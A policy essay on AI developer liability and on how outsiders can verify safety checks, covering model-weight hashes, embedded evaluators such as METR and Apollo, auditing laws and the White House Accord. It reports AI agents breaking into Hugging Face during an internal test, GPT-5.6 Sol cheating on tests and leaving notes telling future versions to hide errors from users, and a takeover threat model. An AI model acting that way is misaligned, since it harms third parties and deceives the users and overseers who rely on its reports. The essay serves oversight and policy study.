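A safe harbour that gives full protection encourages developers to reach the standard but discourages them from going beyond it, because once protected they have no liability left to reduce. Suppose a further test would cost $60 million and halve the remaining risk, from 0.05% to 0.025%. A developer that could be sued for the full $500 billion would pay for the test, because it would cut expected liability by $125 million. A developer inside the safe harbour would save nothing on liability by running it.

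Liccardo relies on competition to solve this. A developer could profit from exceeding the standard if doing so stripped rivals of their protection and won over some of their customers. The extra test would cost Anthropic about eight hours of revenue at its third-quarter pace, so it would not need to win many customers. But the developer would also raise the standard it had to meet next time. With only five large developers, each could watch the others, and all might settle for the same level of testing. European carmakers agreed to do something similar on emissions.

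CAISI could reduce the danger by basing the standard on what testers know how to do, including methods that no developer yet uses. It would also have to decide how long existing models kept their protection after the standard rose. A long grace period would weaken the reward for leading, but a short one could expose a company to liability for a model that had qualified the month before. The centre would make these decisions for several kinds of risk, on a budget of about $10 million and under pressure from companies with a great deal at stake. Liccardo wants barriers against political interference and protection for whistleblowers.

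A more basic problem is that an industry's best practice may not be good enough. Liccardo concedes that tests of AI models have limited reliability, and he avoids fixed rules for that reason. In the earlier example, a model that passed the test with an 80% detection rate still had a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If CAISI accepted that test as best practice, people harmed by such a model would lose their claims under state law. Capping damages for developers that meet the standard, with insurance up to the cap, would still give victims some compensation and developers some reason to keep testing.

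Some other safe harbours require much less. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for the largest harms, including events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, if they published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Elena Gurevich, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objects that it reduces liability to "compliance rituals". Her criticism is fair if a developer can qualify by publishing a report that shows its tests were poor.

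California's SB 813 uses private organisations to judge developers. The original version gave certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage unless they had caused the harm intentionally, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom backed the bill, said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that the type of protection would change. The bill became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Who licenses the certifiers matters a great deal in such a scheme.

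### Liability and internal use

Eli Lifland argues against delaying public release, and in AI Futures Notes he extends that argument to liability. He worries that liability would hold models back from the public but not from a company's own staff, because internal use doesn't cause direct harm. He is "far from confident" about this.

Internal use can cause direct harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and anyone harmed by the break-in would not have to trace the damage through a customer who misused a product. Representative Ro Khanna called for companies whose AI breaks the law to face "liability or criminal sanction" (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026). A law could state plainly that a developer is responsible for what its models do before release. An insurer could then ask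 how the developer's staff use each model, and charge more or refuse cover if staff gave an untested model wide access to the internet.

Liability need not lead to a long delay, either. A developer can lower its expected damages by blocking dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and release the rest of the model on time. Lifland also accepts that delaying public release could be a first step towards delaying internal use, but if that is the aim, he wants supporters of the delay to say so.

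These replies work for a break-in that somebody notices and can trace. They are much weaker for the danger that concerns Lifland most, in which a misaligned model helps build its successor and the harm appears years later. An insurer that covers one year at a time has little reason to charge for that danger now, and after a successful AI takeover there would be no court to sue in. A waiting period on internal research deals with the danger more directly because it applies before any harm occurs.

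## How outsiders can verify that checks were done

Customers, insurers and courts can't see a waiting period on internal research, because it happens inside the company. Most safety tests happen there too, and the public usually learns about them from the company itself, which wants to look careful.

When a developer says it tested a model for eight weeks before release and found it safe, it is making four claims, and an outsider needs different evidence to check each one.

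| Claim | How an outsider can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one released | Compare fingerprints of the two models' weights | Filters and settings can change while the weights stay the same |
| The stated time passed | Dated filings and computer logs | The company may have kept another version off the record |
| The tests were competent | A second team reviews or repeats them | Experts don't agree on what a good test is |
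| The company reported the results faithfully | An outsider reads the original records and publishes its own account | The company chooses what to show and may cut the account |

A developer could run tests that would miss most dangers and still wait the full eight weeks, release exactly the model it tested and report every result accurately.

### What a filed hash proves

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so an assessor may test a version that customers never use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. But assessors who use a model over the internet have to trust the developer about which version they are testing.

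A filed hash would let them check. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. A common method, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, whether the file contains one page of text or the weights of a frontier model. It has three useful properties:

- the same file always gives the same hash;
- changing a single number in the weights gives a completely different hash;
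- nobody can work back from the hash to the weights or, in practice, make a second file with the same hash.

A developer can therefore publish the hash without giving away the model. Suppose it finishes a model on 1 March and files the hash with a public registry, which records the date. The assessors compute the hash of the copy they test and print it in their report. On 26 April an inspector computes the hash of the copy serving customers. If all three match, customers are getting the model the assessors tested, and that model already existed on 1 March. If the developer had retrained it on 20 April, the inspector's hash would not match the other two.

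If a developer files a model with a registry on 1 March, the filing shows only that the model existed by then, and the developer might have finished it in January. If a waiting period starts on the filing date, filing late postpones the end of the wait, but the company could break the rule by using the unfiled model for research in the meantime. The registry would have no record of an unfiled model, so an inspector would have to search the company's computers for it.

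A hash also provides no information about the quality of the tests, since a developer can file the hash of a model it never tested.

Hashes also change with any alteration to a model, however small. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically. Developers would have to file every version and explain each change, and someone would have to decide which changes call for new tests.

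A developer can change what customers use without changing the weights, by altering the filters around a model or the instructions it receives. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own testers had confirmed the fix. But the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration to verify this. If OpenAI had filed hashes of the filters and settings too, outsiders could have confirmed that the configuration had changed, but the institute would still have needed time to test the new one.

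### Competent tests and faithful reports

A fingerprint can't show that a test was competent, so another expert has to judge it. That expert can compare the test with published guidance, such as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends ways to design outside evaluations that give valid results. But METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows that even skilled testers with the right model may not get a firm answer. A reviewer can find obvious gaps in a set of tests much more easily than measure the tests' detection rate.

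To check that a company has reported its results faithfully, an outsider must see more than the public does. METR (2025) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of a later report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. In both reviews, METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

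This kind of review works well if the company's staff are honest and the reviewer knows what to ask for, but less well if the company withholds a damaging document the reviewer doesn't know exists.

A company may also control what the outsider publishes. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and its post disclosed at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. The post reported that Sol cheated frequently, so OpenAI evidently approved some unfavorable findings. Readers still can't know whether METR would have written something different if it hadn't needed approval.

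### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as a way to check all four claims over a long period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing "employee-like access". The team would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. The Indian Express reports that he promised the evaluators desks, access badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment staff.

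He took the idea partly from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank alongside its employees. But those supervisors work for an authority that can order the bank to change, while an embedded evaluator can only publish its findings.

Altman pledged the same day, 12 September, that OpenAI would do so too. Negotiations over the terms were difficult. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

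On 15 October Anthropic announced terms that give six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its risk assessment teams. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

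Anthropic withholds the design of its models from the six evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It generally tries to share the design, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it. The evaluators also keep their work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Some caution is reasonable, since METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time.

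Other evaluators get less. CNA describes three levels of access:

- at the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish;
- at the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge;
- at the highest, which only METR has, they add employee-like access to similar publication rights.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish.

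Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports. He notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports his concern. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

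Redactions also make verification difficult. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, but the company redacted key evidence, so nobody else can check METR's estimate of how fast the models were improving.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four assessors has a different task.

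| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Internal models and systems, with Goodfire's own software | Researchers embedded at OpenAI |
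| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and results, safety documentation | Six weeks from early December |

Apollo will look into whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. The training records are important because tests of the finished model might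 not show how this behaviour began.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property. Apollo can tell readers how these limits affected its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential.

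A separate rule covers conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if it confirms the fact independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses to vouch for it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also prevents Apollo from publishing a claim on an employee's word alone.

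Transluce has published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace, and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

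Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. If OpenAI tested an internal model badly, the board committee may find out, but the public won't learn about it from Transluce's report.

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this task was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depended on further agreement about its scope. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it about whether OpenAI did the checks it described.

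### Less than an employee sees

Altman had promised outsiders the same access as an employee, but Transluce says it isn't getting that. An employee can read the company's Slack and ask any colleague a question. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, Apollo's rules require Apollo to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a skipped test probably won't do so if management will be told. METR has argued that much stronger whistleblower protection is needed to assure the public that companies follow their own policies, and such protection would help most in a case like this.

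Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the agreements. They had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, they may make other staff more careful about what they tell assessors. The three have an obvious grievance, but the published terms of the agreements support their main point.

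OpenAI says it is giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that it wrote its rules with their input to balance access against security and confidentiality. It intends to let Transluce do a second assessment, with broader access, for about eight weeks in early 2027. Some limits are sensible because outsiders may work for rivals. These four groups can investigate questions that no outsider could with only a public model.

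Even so, Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's description of an embedded evaluator. The assessors may discover that a model is deceptive or that a test is weak, but they aren't assigned to check whether OpenAI waited when it said it would or completed every test it promised.

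The limits may also leave the assigned questions unanswered. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo finds no sign of covert misbehaviour, readers should check how much it could see before taking comfort from that.

A court can make a company hand over records it would rather not show. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Lawsuits usually start after something has gone wrong, whereas an embedded evaluator is supposed to find the problem earlier.

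### Private auditors under law

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and wrote much of the agreements themselves. A law could give outsiders a right of access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on private auditors to check large AI developers, much as company law relies on accountants to check financial statements. An auditor with a right to see the records can determine whether a developer ran the tests in its safety framework and described the results accurately. But if the framework includes only weak tests, the developer can pass the audit by running them.

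California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require anyone who performs an AI audit under state law to enrol with a state agency. The agency would publish information about enrolled auditors and let people report misconduct. Careless auditors would find it harder to hide their records from new clients, but enrolling doesn't prove that an auditor is competent.

The original version of California's SB 813 was more ambitious. Under it, the state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models. To get a licence, an organisation had to present a convincing plan for keeping the risks acceptable. It could lose the licence if it failed to follow the plan or lost its independence from the industry.

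The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory behind such schemes in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Each company must hire a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete for clients, so they have a reason to invent cheaper and faster checks. They can also pay for expertise that a government office may struggle to hire.

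Suppose one regulator needs eight weeks to test a model and catches 80% of dangerous ones, while another needs two weeks and catches 40%. On the earlier estimate of $390 million a month, the slower regulator would cost Anthropic about $540 million more in delayed revenue. Anthropic and its rivals would probably choose the faster one. If the state revoked the licence of any regulator that caught less than 80%, the faster one would have to improve or close. A third regulator that caught 80% of dangerous models in four weeks would then win the clients, and society would get the same protection as the eight-week regulator provides, with half the delay.

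Competition helps in this example only because the state can measure the detection rate. Disasters are too rare to show which regulator is worse, so the state would have to test both with planted faults, and it would need its own experts to create those faults.

The small number of developers is also a problem. A private regulator with two of the five developers as clients would lose half its business if one left. The state might hesitate to revoke its licence if that left two developers with nobody to certify their next models. Licensing did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them, and private AI regulators would face a similar temptation.

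### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks for some of the same checks without any legal force. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it is a single page, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". Each company agrees to four layers of control:

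- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them.

The last of these makes named directors responsible for acting on a bad result, which addresses a weakness in many testing schemes. OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach but did not act on them in time. A board committee that received the warnings directly might have stopped the evaluations.

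The outside audit is much less certain. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. One company could give its auditor six months and full records while another offered a week and a slide presentation, and both could claim to have kept the agreement.

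The Accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements to it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge when it did so. OpenAI can plausibly satisfy the Accord by giving far less access than an employee has, so it benefits if outsiders judge it by the Accord.

### Evidence for a delay

Anthropic's six-week training delay is a good test of these methods because almost all the evidence is inside the company. METR's six embedded employees could examine much of it, and Anthropic could not veto their findings about its practices. Tech Trenches therefore goes too far when it complains that no version of the training calendar exists "that anyone else can audit". To verify the delay, METR's employees would have to confirm four things.

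Outsiders would first need evidence that Anthropic had planned to start in November. Useful records would include reservations of computing power, approved budgets and staff schedules, all dated before the decision to wait. The company's October prospectus discloses the delay but doesn't contain the original plan.

METR would also have to find out whether the delay was a choice. Anthropic gave up something by waiting if the data, code and chips were ready in November, but if the data was not ready until January, the company missed its schedule, as one critic alleged. Project records and interviews with the engineers should make this fairly clear.

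The January start is easier to prove. Training begins from random weights. Anthropic could generate them from a figure that nobody could have known earlier, such as the result of a public lottery drawn that week, and file a hash of them. METR could then repeat a short stretch of the training to confirm that the first checkpoint came from those weights. This would show that the run had not begun before the draw.

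It would not rule out a second, secret run. To check for one, METR would compare the computing power Anthropic had with the jobs in its records. If a large training run needs 10% of the company's chips for three months, and the records account for 98% of their use, the remaining 2% is too little for a hidden run of that size. Cloud companies and data-centre operators have their own usage records, which Anthropic would find harder to alter.

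Finally, METR would need to know what Anthropic had to achieve before it resumed. The company could write down its security and alignment standards now and file a hash of the document, so the details could stay secret from attackers. When training starts, METR could read the document, confirm that it matches the hash, and judge whether Anthropic had met the standards or quietly lowered them.

The 14-day wait before a new model can help with capability research needs a different record. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay mentions neither a log of which jobs use the new model during those days nor anyone assigned to check one. A hash filed at the end of training would establish the first day of the wait. Anthropic would then record every job that used the model and the purpose of each job, and METR would inspect a random sample.

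Suppose there were 20,000 jobs and METR inspected 300 at random. If 1% of the jobs broke the rule, METR would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% did, the chance would fall to 26%. Those 20 jobs might still include the one that mattered most. METR could improve its chances by inspecting all the largest jobs and sampling the rest. It would still have to decide whether a job labelled as safety research was really meant to make the next model more capable.
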